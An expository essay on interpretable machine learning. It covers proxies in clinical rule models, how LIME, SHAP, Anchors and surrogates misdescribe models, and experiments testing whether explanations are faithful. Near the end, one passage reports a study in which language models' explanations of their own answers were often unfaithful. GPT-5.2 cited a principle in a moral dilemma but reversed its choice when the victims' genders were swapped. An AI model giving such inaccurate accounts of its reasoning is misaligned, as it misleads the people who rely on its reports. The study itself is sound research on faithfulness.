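The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, so a high ratio is a good sign. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two disputed rules apply to ratios above about 337 and 342. Because these thresholds are just above the average, the rules exclude everyone whose ratio was missing.

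About 60% of patients whose ratio was measured were intubated, compared with 6% of those without a measurement. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of those who were not. The clinicians' low estimate was right for the patients who were not intubated, but most patients who matched the rule were intubated, which raised the group's death rate to about 10%.

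### Agreement for different reasons

Gennatas and colleagues also asked which inputs mattered most. They trained one model to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings, and the oxygen ratio ranked first in both, but for different reasons. The clinicians had rated the ratio as a sign of the lungs' condition, whereas in the data it largely indicated who had a breathing tube. It was a proxy, an input that predicts the outcome because it stands in for something missing from the model's inputs. Anyone who compared only the two rankings would have wrongly concluded that the clinicians' judgment matched the data.

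The rule ratings exposed the proxy only where the two reasons pointed in opposite directions:

| Rule applies to | What the lungs suggest | What having a measurement suggests | Clinicians and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high measured ratio | Lower risk | Higher risk | Disagree |
| A low measured ratio | Higher risk | Higher risk | Agree |

A doctor would approve the rule "IF the oxygen ratio is low THEN higher risk". But the rule could work in these data partly because it identifies patients with breathing tubes, and it could work less well in a hospital that measures every patient's ratio. We can't detect this from the clinicians' ratings, because low oxygen and a breathing tube both suggest higher risk.

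It is less certain how much the 126-rule model itself relied on the proxy, because the lists of important inputs came from other models. The researchers could also use the other inputs to predict with 97% accuracy whether a patient was intubated. This shows that the information was available, but not how much the rules used it.

### Removing the disputed rules

To see whether the clinicians' ratings could improve predictions, Gennatas and colleagues sorted the rules by disagreement and removed the most disputed ones step by step. They trained each version on the 2001–2008 data and tested it on three groups of patients.

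Removing rules made predictions worse on patients held back from the same data. Removing the most disputed rules improved predictions on the same patients after the database team had recalculated many of their values, and also on new patients from 2008 to 2012. But performance on both later datasets fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians' judgments most closely matched the data.

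Gennatas and colleagues attribute this loss to oversimplification, and suggest that rating all 2,000 candidates would have left more good rules to choose from. Another reason may be that filtering by disagreement removes sound rules along with faulty ones. The table of disputed rules includes rules on urea, bilirubin and old age, where the researchers themselves say the clinicians were wrong.

The filtered models also needed less data. Their performance levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with 800 for models that used all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the later version of the data, which supports their view that the ratings help mainly when conditions change. A useful comparison would be a model with the same number of rules removed at random, because a shorter model may perform better on changed data whichever rules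 are removed.

A gentler version keeps every rule but makes disputed ones more expensive. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ Σ (|ΔRankₖ| / SDₖ) · |cₖ|,

where SDₖ measures how much the clinicians differed among themselves about rule k. A ΔRank of 40 counts twice as much with an SD of 0.5 as with an SD of 1. The number λ sets how far to trust the clinicians over the data. Developers usually choose such numbers by testing on held-out patients, but if those patients come from the same source as the training data, the test will favour λ = 0 and the clinicians' knowledge will have no effect. Gennatas and colleagues therefore call for separate validation data, ideally from another hospital. All of theirs came from one.

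*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024) overstates the clinicians' part when it concludes from this study that people can spot and remove rules that will not hold elsewhere. The clinicians only rated risks, and never had to say whether a rule was spurious. The researchers had to investigate each disagreement to find out whether the data or the clinicians were wrong.

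Later projects have adopted the method. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), clinicians rated rules about which children in intensive care were ready to come off a breathing tube. The researchers described the most disputed rules and speculated about the reasons, which is weaker evidence than confirming an error with the people who keep the database. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026) describes a warning system for unstable patients that started from 3,198 rules. A statistical filter reduced these to 389 before experts selected from them. Reviewing 389 rules at 20 seconds each would take one person more than two hours.

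### What a reader can notice

Readers are most likely to catch a rule that points in the wrong direction, as with asthma, or one that uses an input with no obvious connection to the outcome, such as the weekday in the toy hospital. They may also notice strange numbers. In the additive pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which the database used for normal rates. A threshold of 337 close to an average of 332.6 is a similar clue, but only to someone who knows how the researchers filled in missing values.

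A proxy is much harder to catch when it is also a sensible input. High urea can be a sign of kidney damage or heart failure, so a doctor would have no reason to question "IF urea is below 30 THEN lower risk". Most patients in the pneumonia data had a urea value of 0, which could mean either a normal result or a missing one. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the rule partly reflects doctors' first impressions and could be less reliable in a hospital that tests everyone.

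To find such a proxy, a reviewer needs to know how each value got into the record, which the rule does not show. A nurse who knows when staff order a test may be more helpful than a specialist who knows what the result means. Once the reviewer suspects a particular proxy, they can check the rule separately in each group, as Gennatas and colleagues did for patients with and without breathing tubes.

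### Rules extracted from text classifiers

Networks that classify text have no written rules to read, but researchers can search for phrases that trigger a particular prediction. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every book review in the training data is positive and every film review is negative. A model might then learn the rule "this book → positive" and apply it even to "this book is badly written".

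Their program first looks for frequent phrases strongly associated with one of the model's predictions. It then inserts each phrase into other texts that the model is undecided about. If the model then usually makes the associated prediction, the program reports the phrase as a rule. One such rule was "because he's → negative". The new texts can be ungrammatical, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ from the model's training texts.

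Researchers tested the program by adding nonsense phrases, such as "acceptable retrieval conditional", to training texts, mostly ones with the same label. When the phrases were common and closely tied to the label, the program found them in three of four datasets.

Four machine-learning developers then judged whether rules from the original datasets were "wrong reasons", meaning incomprehensible or implausible. On one dataset they agreed completely, partly because some rules consisted of stray punctuation. For one model of film reviews, they agreed no more often than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to very short rules such as "n't → negative". Negative reviews contain many words like "isn't" and "doesn't", but a positive review might say "you won't be bored". People find patterns like this one and the oxygen ratio hardest to judge because they make some sense.

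The developers did not judge the planted phrases, so the study does not measure how often people would catch a shortcut known to be there. Julius Adebayo and colleagues have run such tests on explanations fitted after training.

A reader of rules can easily confuse a pattern that exists in the data with one that a model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for each separately. A language model proposes suspicious patterns as true-or-false checks written in code, such as whether a text contains the word "never". Ravuru and Srivastava use statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, they conclude that the classifier was using the pattern.

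They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on. In a separate test on sentiment, none of the patterns affected the classifier's predictions.

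These verdicts are less precise for individual patterns. When a text contained several patterns, the rewriting usually removed them all at once, so any of them could have caused a fall in probability.

Still, the difference between BERT and RoBERTa weakens the inference that Caruana and colleagues drew from the asthma rule. Both models were trained on the same data, and a reader who correctly identified all ten patterns and assumed that both models had learned them would have been wrong about one for BERT and four for RoBERTa. The pneumonia network may well have learned that asthma lowers the risk. To find out, the researchers could have added or removed asthma in patients' records and checked whether the network's predictions changed.

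## How explanations fitted after training fail

Researchers today would probably start with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, to find out what the pneumonia network had learned about asthma. The best-known methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on models that are too complicated to print. Each method replaces the model with something simpler, and how it can mislead depends on what it simplifies.

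### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random parts.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
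5. Choose a few of the parts and fit a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from them.

The formula g minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the model's output for copy z and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the copy's weight. D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how large a neighbourhood counts. The reader sees the formula's coefficients, for instance that "sneezing" counted towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" against it.

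LIME approximates the model near a single input with a linear formula, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge may fit badly even there. The parts of the input that the formula uses may also be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of image patches can't explain the label.

The toy hospital shows what the coefficients leave out. Its model predicts high risk after an earlier stroke or if a clerk opened the file on a Monday. Imagine a stricter model that requires both, and a patient who has both:

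| Version of the patient's record | Toy model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke, Monday | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke only | 1 | 0 |
| Monday only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear formula for each model gives the stroke and the Monday a coefficient of 0.5 each. The constant is 0.25 for the toy model, which computes OR, and −0.25 for the stricter one, which computes AND. A reader who saw only the coefficients could not tell the two models apart.

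When σ is very small, the version with neither feature gets almost no weight, so the coefficients approach 0 for the toy model and 1 for the stricter one. These values are correct in a narrow sense, because removing one feature changes only the stricter model's output. But the same prediction of the toy model now has an explanation in which neither feature matters. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated other sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

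### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP, which divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses Shapley values, a way of sharing out a group's winnings in game theory. Imagine revealing a patient's features one at a time and noting how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's share is its average change over every possible order. In symbols,

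φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where M is the number of features, the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof doesn't specify how to calculate v(S), and some ways of calculating it can give credit to a feature the model never uses.

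Suppose a hospital's model predicts high risk for every pneumonia patient who arrives by ambulance, and low risk for everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, arrival by ambulance and low blood oxygen usually go together:

| | Low oxygen | Normal oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 275 | 25 |
| No ambulance | 25 | 675 |

Suppose a patient has low oxygen and came by ambulance. Before we know either fact, the model's expected output is 0.30. If we learn about the ambulance first, it rises to 1, and the oxygen level adds nothing. If we learn about the oxygen first, it rises to 275/300, or about 0.92, and the ambulance adds the remaining 0.08. Averaging the two orders gives the ambulance 0.39 and oxygen 0.31, so oxygen gets 44% of the credit although the model does not use it.

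This calculation follows the definition of SHAP, which uses expected outputs given the known features. Lundberg and Lee also allow a simplification that treats features as independent and fills in unknown values from the whole population. With this simplification, low oxygen leaves the expected output at 0.30, so oxygen gets 0 and the ambulance gets 0.70. In this case the simplification describes the model better than the quantity it approximates does, but it can run the model on combinations of values that no real patient has.

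An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, so practical versions estimate the shares. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear formula much as LIME does, but with weights that follow from the three requirements.

### Anchors and global surrogates

Anchors, a later method from the developers of LIME, explains a prediction with an IF-THEN rule. In a classifier of opinions, for instance, the words "not bad" might be an anchor for "positive". *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method searches for a rule. Anchors starts with an empty rule and proposes conditions to add. For each one, it draws sample inputs that satisfy the longer rule and checks how often the model's prediction stays the same. It then adds the most precise condition and repeats, looking for a rule that reaches a chosen precision and covers as many inputs as possible.

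An anchor is an approximate abductive explanation. It is a rule that makes the prediction very likely among the sampled inputs but does not guarantee it. With a required precision of 95%, up to one in twenty of the sampled inputs that match the rule can get a different prediction.

The second, simpler model that Rudin objects to is called a global surrogate. It is often a decision tree or rule set, which a developer trains to predict the original model's outputs on a whole dataset. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, state the assumption behind using surrogates as explanations, which is that if the approximation is good, the rules reflect the statistical properties of the complex model. They compared five programs that extract rules from neural networks, using eight measures on 15 datasets, and did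 not find enough evidence that any was superior.

A surrogate can fit the ambulance model well and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose the developer trains the surrogate only on clinical measurements, because doctors want medical reasons, and gets the rule "IF oxygen is low THEN high risk". The rule agrees with the model on 275 + 675 = 950 of the 1,000 patients, a fidelity of 95%. Its fidelity would be about the same on new patients from the same hospital, and any lung specialist would approve it.

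Then the ambulance crews go on strike. Of the next 1,000 patients, 300 again have low oxygen, but only 60 patients come by ambulance, all of them with low oxygen. The surrogate predicts high risk for 300 patients and the model for 60. Overall fidelity falls to 76%, and among the patients with low oxygen it falls from 92% to 20%. A doctor who relied on the printed rule would expect the software to flag 240 patients whom it rates as low risk.

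The rule described a relationship between the patients' oxygen levels and how they travelled. That relationship ended, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

Vilone and Longo point out that a conflict between extracted rules and expert knowledge can indicate a problem in the original model. But a strange rule may also come from a poor surrogate. In the ambulance example, there is a serious problem even though the extracted rules don't conflict with expert knowledge.

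### LIME's errors on credit decisions

Such mistakes are easiest to measure when researchers know the model's true rules. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, trained rule sets on three credit datasets and compared several ways of explaining the positive predictions. A positive prediction here is one that calls for an explanation, such as refusing a loan. The methods included LIME, whose output the researchers could express as conditions such as "income under 5,000".

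They then used the explanations alone to make predictions for the test set, counting anyone who matched an explanation as positive. They measured the false positive rate, which by the usual definition is the share of the model's negative cases that the explanations wrongly count as positive. The rate for the model's own rules was 0% on all three datasets. The rate for LIME was 19.78% on credit-risk data from the company FICO, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications. The loan test set had only 96 applicants, so 3.33% is at most three people.

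A person who reads "refused because income is under 5,000" will expect the same result for others with that income, even if LIME's explanations are meant to hold only near one applicant, as its defenders could object. The test measures how often that expectation would be wrong.

A false positive rate of 0% shows that an explanation doesn't apply too widely, but the explanation can still include unnecessary conditions. Zhong and colleagues wanted to help lenders keep their models secret, so they count an explanation as faithful even if it adds conditions to the rule the model applied. If the model refuses everyone with an income under 5,000, "income under 5,000 and aged 20 or under" also scores 0%, since everyone who matches it is refused. An applicant could wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help.

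Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its values show how important the features are, not how the model combines them. In the two hospital models, for example, the stroke and the Monday each get a SHAP value of 0.5 when measured against a patient with neither feature, whether the model requires both features or only one.

### Rules that contradict each other

Siala and colleagues repeated the original Anchors experiments, with three datasets and four kinds of model. The models predicted whether people earned over $50,000, whether released prisoners would reoffend, and whether loans would turn out badly. They generated anchors for everyone in the validation data and searched for pairs of anchors that gave different predictions but could apply to the same person.

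Contradictions appeared in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the share that contradicted each other ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on reoffending data to 9.38% for logistic regression on loan data.

These percentages are far below the roughly 50% that the same study found in learned rule sets, but a contradiction between anchors is a more serious fault. A rule set can contain conflicting rules and still describe the model exactly, because the model includes a procedure for choosing between them. An anchor is supposed to give conditions that are enough for the prediction. Since the model gives one output per person, two conflicting anchors that apply to the same person cannot both be right. The study counts pairs of rules but does not report how many real people matched two conflicting ones.

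Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the underlying model predicts better. The loan data do not fit this well. Logistic regression had the highest share of contradictory pairs there, although it predicted the test data more accurately than the boosted trees and the neural network did.

Surrogates have a similar problem. CFIRE, a program by Müller and colleagues, builds a surrogate from many local explanations. It runs a method such as LIME on each sample, finds groups of features that are often important together, and draws boxes around samples that the model puts in the same class. Each box becomes a rule, such as "IF age is between 40 and 55 AND income is between 20,000 and 30,000 THEN refuse". CFIRE then searches for a small set of boxes for each class.

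Because CFIRE builds the rules for each class separately, rules for several classes can cover the same input. The program then uses the rule that was most accurate on the samples. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, counted how often this happens, using 700 small neural networks trained on 14 tasks. These are the averages for 50 networks trained on HELOC, a dataset about home credit:

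| Source of local explanations | Fidelity (F1) | Number of rules | Inputs covered by rules for more than one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.87 | 23.3 | 79.3% |
| LIME | 0.87 | 8.4 | 30.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 10.5 | 29.4% |

F1 combines two kinds of error into one score, where 1 means perfect agreement. With Kernel SHAP, the surrogate agreed well with the networks, but about four in five inputs had rules pointing to different classes. The score does not reflect these conflicts because it is calculated only from the final answer, after the program has chosen between the rules.

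All three rows use the same networks. Kernel SHAP and LIME led to equally high fidelity with very different numbers of rules, so the score does not help decide which set of rules, if either, resembles what the networks compute. Müller and colleagues treat agreement with the model's outputs as a measure of faithfulness, but this field also calls that agreement fidelity.

When Müller and colleagues deleted rules that seldom decided a prediction, the rule sets shrank by 31% to 45% on average, depending on the source of the local explanations, while average F1 on new data fell by less than 0.1%. An expert could therefore have spent a third of a review on rules that made almost no difference even to the surrogate. The deletions also reduced the share of ambiguous inputs by about a third to a half on average, though some tasks remained highly ambiguous.

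### Planting a known artefact

Post-hoc explanations can reveal problems with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94% of test messages correctly, but the words LIME highlighted showed that something was wrong. They included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were about atheism.

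In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations fitted after training reveal a spurious correlation when the user does not know what to look for. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

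To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as "spurious" if more than 85% of these images moved to the artefact's class, and as "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every class and artefact. They therefore knew which networks used the artefact before they looked at any explanation.

They examined three kinds of explanation:

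- **Feature attribution** produces a heat map of the pixels that matter most. The study used four such methods.
- **Concept activation** measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, with example images to define it.
- **Training point ranking** lists the training images that most affected the model's result for a given image.

For the heat maps, the researchers compared each one with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age were:

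| Heat map method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network, image has the tag | Network relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but largely missed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag when the network did not rely on it. For dog breeds, the gradient method's maps matched the ideal more closely for normal networks (0.76) than for those that relied on the tag (0.71).

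Users who don't suspect a tag may have only untagged images to inspect. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of the spurious and normal networks, reasoning that similar maps would give users no warning. They conclude that the maps did not reveal the tag. But with three of the four methods, the similarity for bone age was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. The tables don't compare two normal networks, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference was due to the tag.

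Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even then. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. This method was less prone to false alarms.

Training point ranking had a similar limitation. If the user chose an image with the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality check, improved when the network relied on the artefact, so a user who used that check could become more confident in a faulty model.

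### Would people reject the faulty model?

The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible artefacts. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
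|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation tended to reject the spurious model. But even without a warning, people gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 with none. Heat maps and concept activation also led to lower ratings for the spurious model than for the normal one. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

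The study covers only image networks, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that results may differ for other kinds of data. The difference from the newsgroup example may be partly because readers can identify the problem from a highlighted word but have to interpret a faint pattern on a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues also cite several studies showing that people can manipulate post-hoc explanations to misrepresent a model.

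### Signals that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can extract. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether the network relied on a spurious signal. They scored each explanation method by the classifier's accuracy on networks it had not seen, where 0.5 is chance.

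For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. They did this for heat maps, influential training examples and a method that extracts concepts from the network. Overall scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00.

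For one of the two sets of shapes, the classifier used the networks' heat maps to identify with 100% accuracy which ones relied on the square. It did so even when the images didn't contain the square and came from unrelated classes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person would see no obvious sign of this reliance in these maps.

They also criticize the similarity scores in the earlier study. In a constructed example, ideal heat maps scored 1.000 against the correct answer, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Their own score gave the ideal maps 0.82 and the noise 0.51. This supports the worry that a similarity score means little without a baseline.

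The two studies are compatible, because they test different readers. The classifier also had an advantage over people looking for an unknown artefact, because somebody had already chosen the artefact, built 70 networks that relied on it, and labelled their explanations. The study does not show that a classifier trained on squares would detect a network that relies on stripes. A correct verdict of "spurious" also does not show that the heat map describes the computation, since the classifier could be detecting a side effect of training on altered images.

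### What a printed model avoids

Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly. If the software runs the printed rules, several of these failures cannot occur:

| Failure of post-hoc explanations | Does it affect a printed model? |
|---|---|
| The explanation predicts something different from the model | No |
| Different methods or settings give different explanations | No |
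| The explanation includes an input that the model never uses | No |
| The explanation doesn't show how the features combine | Sometimes |
| Rules for different outcomes apply to the same person | Sometimes |
| The reader doesn't recognize a spurious pattern | Yes |

The first three answers depend on the printout being complete. If a developer prints only some of a model's conditions, as with HyperANFIS, or simplifies the printed rules without changing the software, the printout becomes a surrogate and can fail as other surrogates do.

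A printed rule shows whether its conditions are joined by AND or OR, which LIME's coefficients and SHAP values may not show. But in a fuzzy model the reader still needs the formula. In KANFIS, for example, a rule that joins two conditions with AND can contribute more than half its maximum even when one of them fails completely.

When a learned rule set contains conflicting rules, printing its procedure for choosing between them completes the description of the rule set. But CFIRE's procedure is part of the surrogate, so readers would learn nothing about the neural network from seeing it printed.

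Reading a printed model helps people notice a spurious pattern only if the pattern looks odd. A lung specialist would probably question "IF the patient arrived by ambulance THEN high risk". But the oxygen ratio in the intensive-care study was a sensible input, and an exact printout of the rule did not reveal that it also happened to indicate who had a breathing tube.

On some data, a readable model is almost as accurate as less readable ones. On the FICO data, the rule set that Zhong and colleagues trained was right for 71.3% of test cases, compared with 72.5% for a random forest and 73.0% for boosted trees. On the loan applications, it was the most accurate of the three. A lender with data like these has little reason to accept an explanation that may be wrong. Making a readable model for X-rays is harder, because the model receives each image as thousands of pixels. A rule about individual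 pixels would be faithful to the model's computation, but no radiologist could say whether it made sense.

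## Testing whether a rule describes the computation

A nurse can check the whole stroke list by hand, but testing a single rule in a larger model usually takes an experiment. An experimenter changes the rule or an input, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as the rule implies. The result does not depend on whether anyone finds the rule convincing.

Researchers have seldom designed such experiments for rules. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted evaluation measures from 362 papers into 41 groups. For rule sets and trees that stand in for another model, 34 papers proposed ways to measure whether the two models' outputs agree. Three papers proposed comparing the reasons behind the outputs, and one proposed breaking a rule's conditions to see whether the prediction changes.

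### Removing a rule

To test rule k, we delete it, leave everything else as it was, and run both versions on the same patients. The rule's effect is

average of |y(x) − y₋ₖ(x)|,

where y is the full model's output and y₋ₖ is the output without the rule.

A change in accuracy is a poor test of whether rules describe a model's computation, because accuracy can improve while the model's behaviour changes. *Relevance-Aware Rule* (2026) compared ways of deleting conditions from the rules in decision trees. On trees from Interpretable AI, a method from 1987 raised accuracy by an average of 0.75 percentage points across eight datasets. But after the deletions, an average of about 51% of test cases matched multiple rules that predicted different classes, which never happens in the original tree. The algorithm by Izza and colleagues caused no such conflicts and left accuracy unchanged.

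Deleting a rule can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that rule. Suppose two rules fire equally for a patient, both predict a risk of 20%, and no other rule fires. If we delete either one, the other gets all the weight and the output is still 20%. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of the same problem with deleting inputs, since a redundant input can take over from the deleted one. Deleting rules in pairs would reveal this redundancy, but a model with 175 rules has 15,225 pairs.

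Some researchers retrain the model after removing a rule. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, predicts how people choose between two lotteries by mixing twelve readable rules, such as comparing the lotteries' most likely outcomes. The importance of rule f is

φ(f) = (error without f − error of the full model) / error of the full model,

where the researcher measures the error on new choices, after fitting the weights of the remaining rules again. This shows whether a model of this kind needs the rule to predict well. It is weaker evidence about whether the original model used the rule, because the retrained model may have learned to manage without it.

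### Changing an input

A rule implies that its conditions matter. To test this, we take a patient who meets them, change a value so that one condition fails, and measure how much the output changes. We can also change an input that the rule leaves out. If the output changes, the rule is not a complete reason for the prediction. In HyperANFIS, for example, changing one of the 26 measurements that a printed rule leaves out could change the prediction.

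Changing one input at a time can miss inputs the model uses, because another input may be enough to keep the output the same. In the toy hospital, a patient with both an earlier stroke and a Monday file stays at "high risk" unless we change both.

The altered record should also describe a plausible patient. If we change a patient's age from 70 to 5 and leave everything else alone, the output may show only how the model handles unrealistic records. And testing a thousand altered records can't establish with certainty how the model handles the rest, unlike the satisfiability checks, which cover every possible record.

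Researchers can also alter the model and see whether the explanation changes. One test that Dembinsky and colleagues describe replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones. If the explanation stays much the same, it probably did not describe what the model had learned. A developer could use this test to catch sensible-looking rules that have little to do with the software. But passing is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because it can respond to the parameters and still describe them badly.

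Three of the reviewed papers proposed comparing a model's reasons with those of its rule-based substitute. A typical version applies SHAP to both and checks whether the same features rank highest. This test has a different weakness, because agreement is only as informative as the SHAP values. Under one definition, SHAP gave blood oxygen 44% of the credit in a model that did not use it.

### Each rule's share of a prediction

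In a neuro-fuzzy model, the normalized weight wₖ is rule k's share of the average for one patient. Averaging it over all patients gives an overall share w̄ₖ. Seror calculates these shares for the lottery model, along with an effective number of rules,

N = 1 / Σ w̄ₖ².

If three rules have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, N is about 2.7, close to the 3 it would be if the model used all three equally.

In the lottery model, two rules, "always choose the left option" and "always choose the right option", received roughly half of the total share. Seror takes this as a sign that many participants were not paying attention. Equal weights on these two rules cancel out and pull the prediction towards 50%, so a rule can have a large share even if it ignores the content of the lotteries. Seror also warns that a rule with a large share can be redundant, because other rules usually lead to the same choice,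 and that a rarely used rule can strongly affect a few choices.

Developers sometimes use shares to decide which rules to delete. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) adds up each rule's firing strength over the dataset and removes any rule with less than 1% of the total. This could remove a rule that determines many predictions. Suppose rule A fires at 0.5 for 90 patients, and only rule B fires for the other 10, at 0.004. The developer would delete rule B because it has about 0.09% of the total firing strength, even though normalization gives it all the weight for those 10 patients, as it did for the 20-year-old in the two-rule stroke model.

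*Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) cites earlier research that found IF-THEN rules are not a valid way to explain the output of TSK models. This is a fair warning about reading rules one at a time, but too strong for a complete rule base printed with its membership functions and averaging formula.

### Predicting the model from its rules

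In a forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, but they list forward simulation as a way to measure fidelity when an explanation cannot produce predictions by itself. These positions are compatible because participants use the explanation rather than say whether they like it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds a harder task, counterfactual simulation, in which people change an input to get a different prediction.

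*Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) describes a 2011 study in which 51 non-experts classified cases using decision tables, trees and rules, while researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. When participants have the whole model on paper, their scores measure how easy the model is to follow. To test whether the printed model matches the software, researchers must compare participants' answers with the software's outputs, not with an answer key derived from the printed model.

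Experts have a particular problem with this task, because they may answer from their knowledge of medicine instead of the rules. The instructions for a user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) told participants to rely only on the model's structure, which might not reflect reality. Another safeguard is to find out how well people predict without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define

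normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If a cardiologist predicts 60% of outputs correctly without the rule and 80% with it, the gain is 0.5, so the rule removed half the errors.

Mayne and colleagues used this to test explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, with other language models making the predictions. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations were informative but left most errors in place. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

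The researchers treat an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This definition is too loose, because it can count an explanation as faithful when it only cites a proxy for what the model uses. For example, the ambulance model rates 300 of 1,000 pneumonia patients as high risk because they came by ambulance, and it does not use oxygen levels. Someone who always guesses "low risk" predicts the model's rating correctly for 70% of patients. With the rule "IF oxygen is low THEN high risk", the same person is correct for 95%, a normalized gain of 0.83.

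Well-chosen test cases can expose this. The oxygen rule is wrong for all 50 patients whose oxygen level and means of arrival point to different predictions. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real datasets so that the combinations of inputs would be natural. This avoids nonsensical cases, but real data also contain few of the unusual combinations that distinguish a proxy from the input it stands in for.

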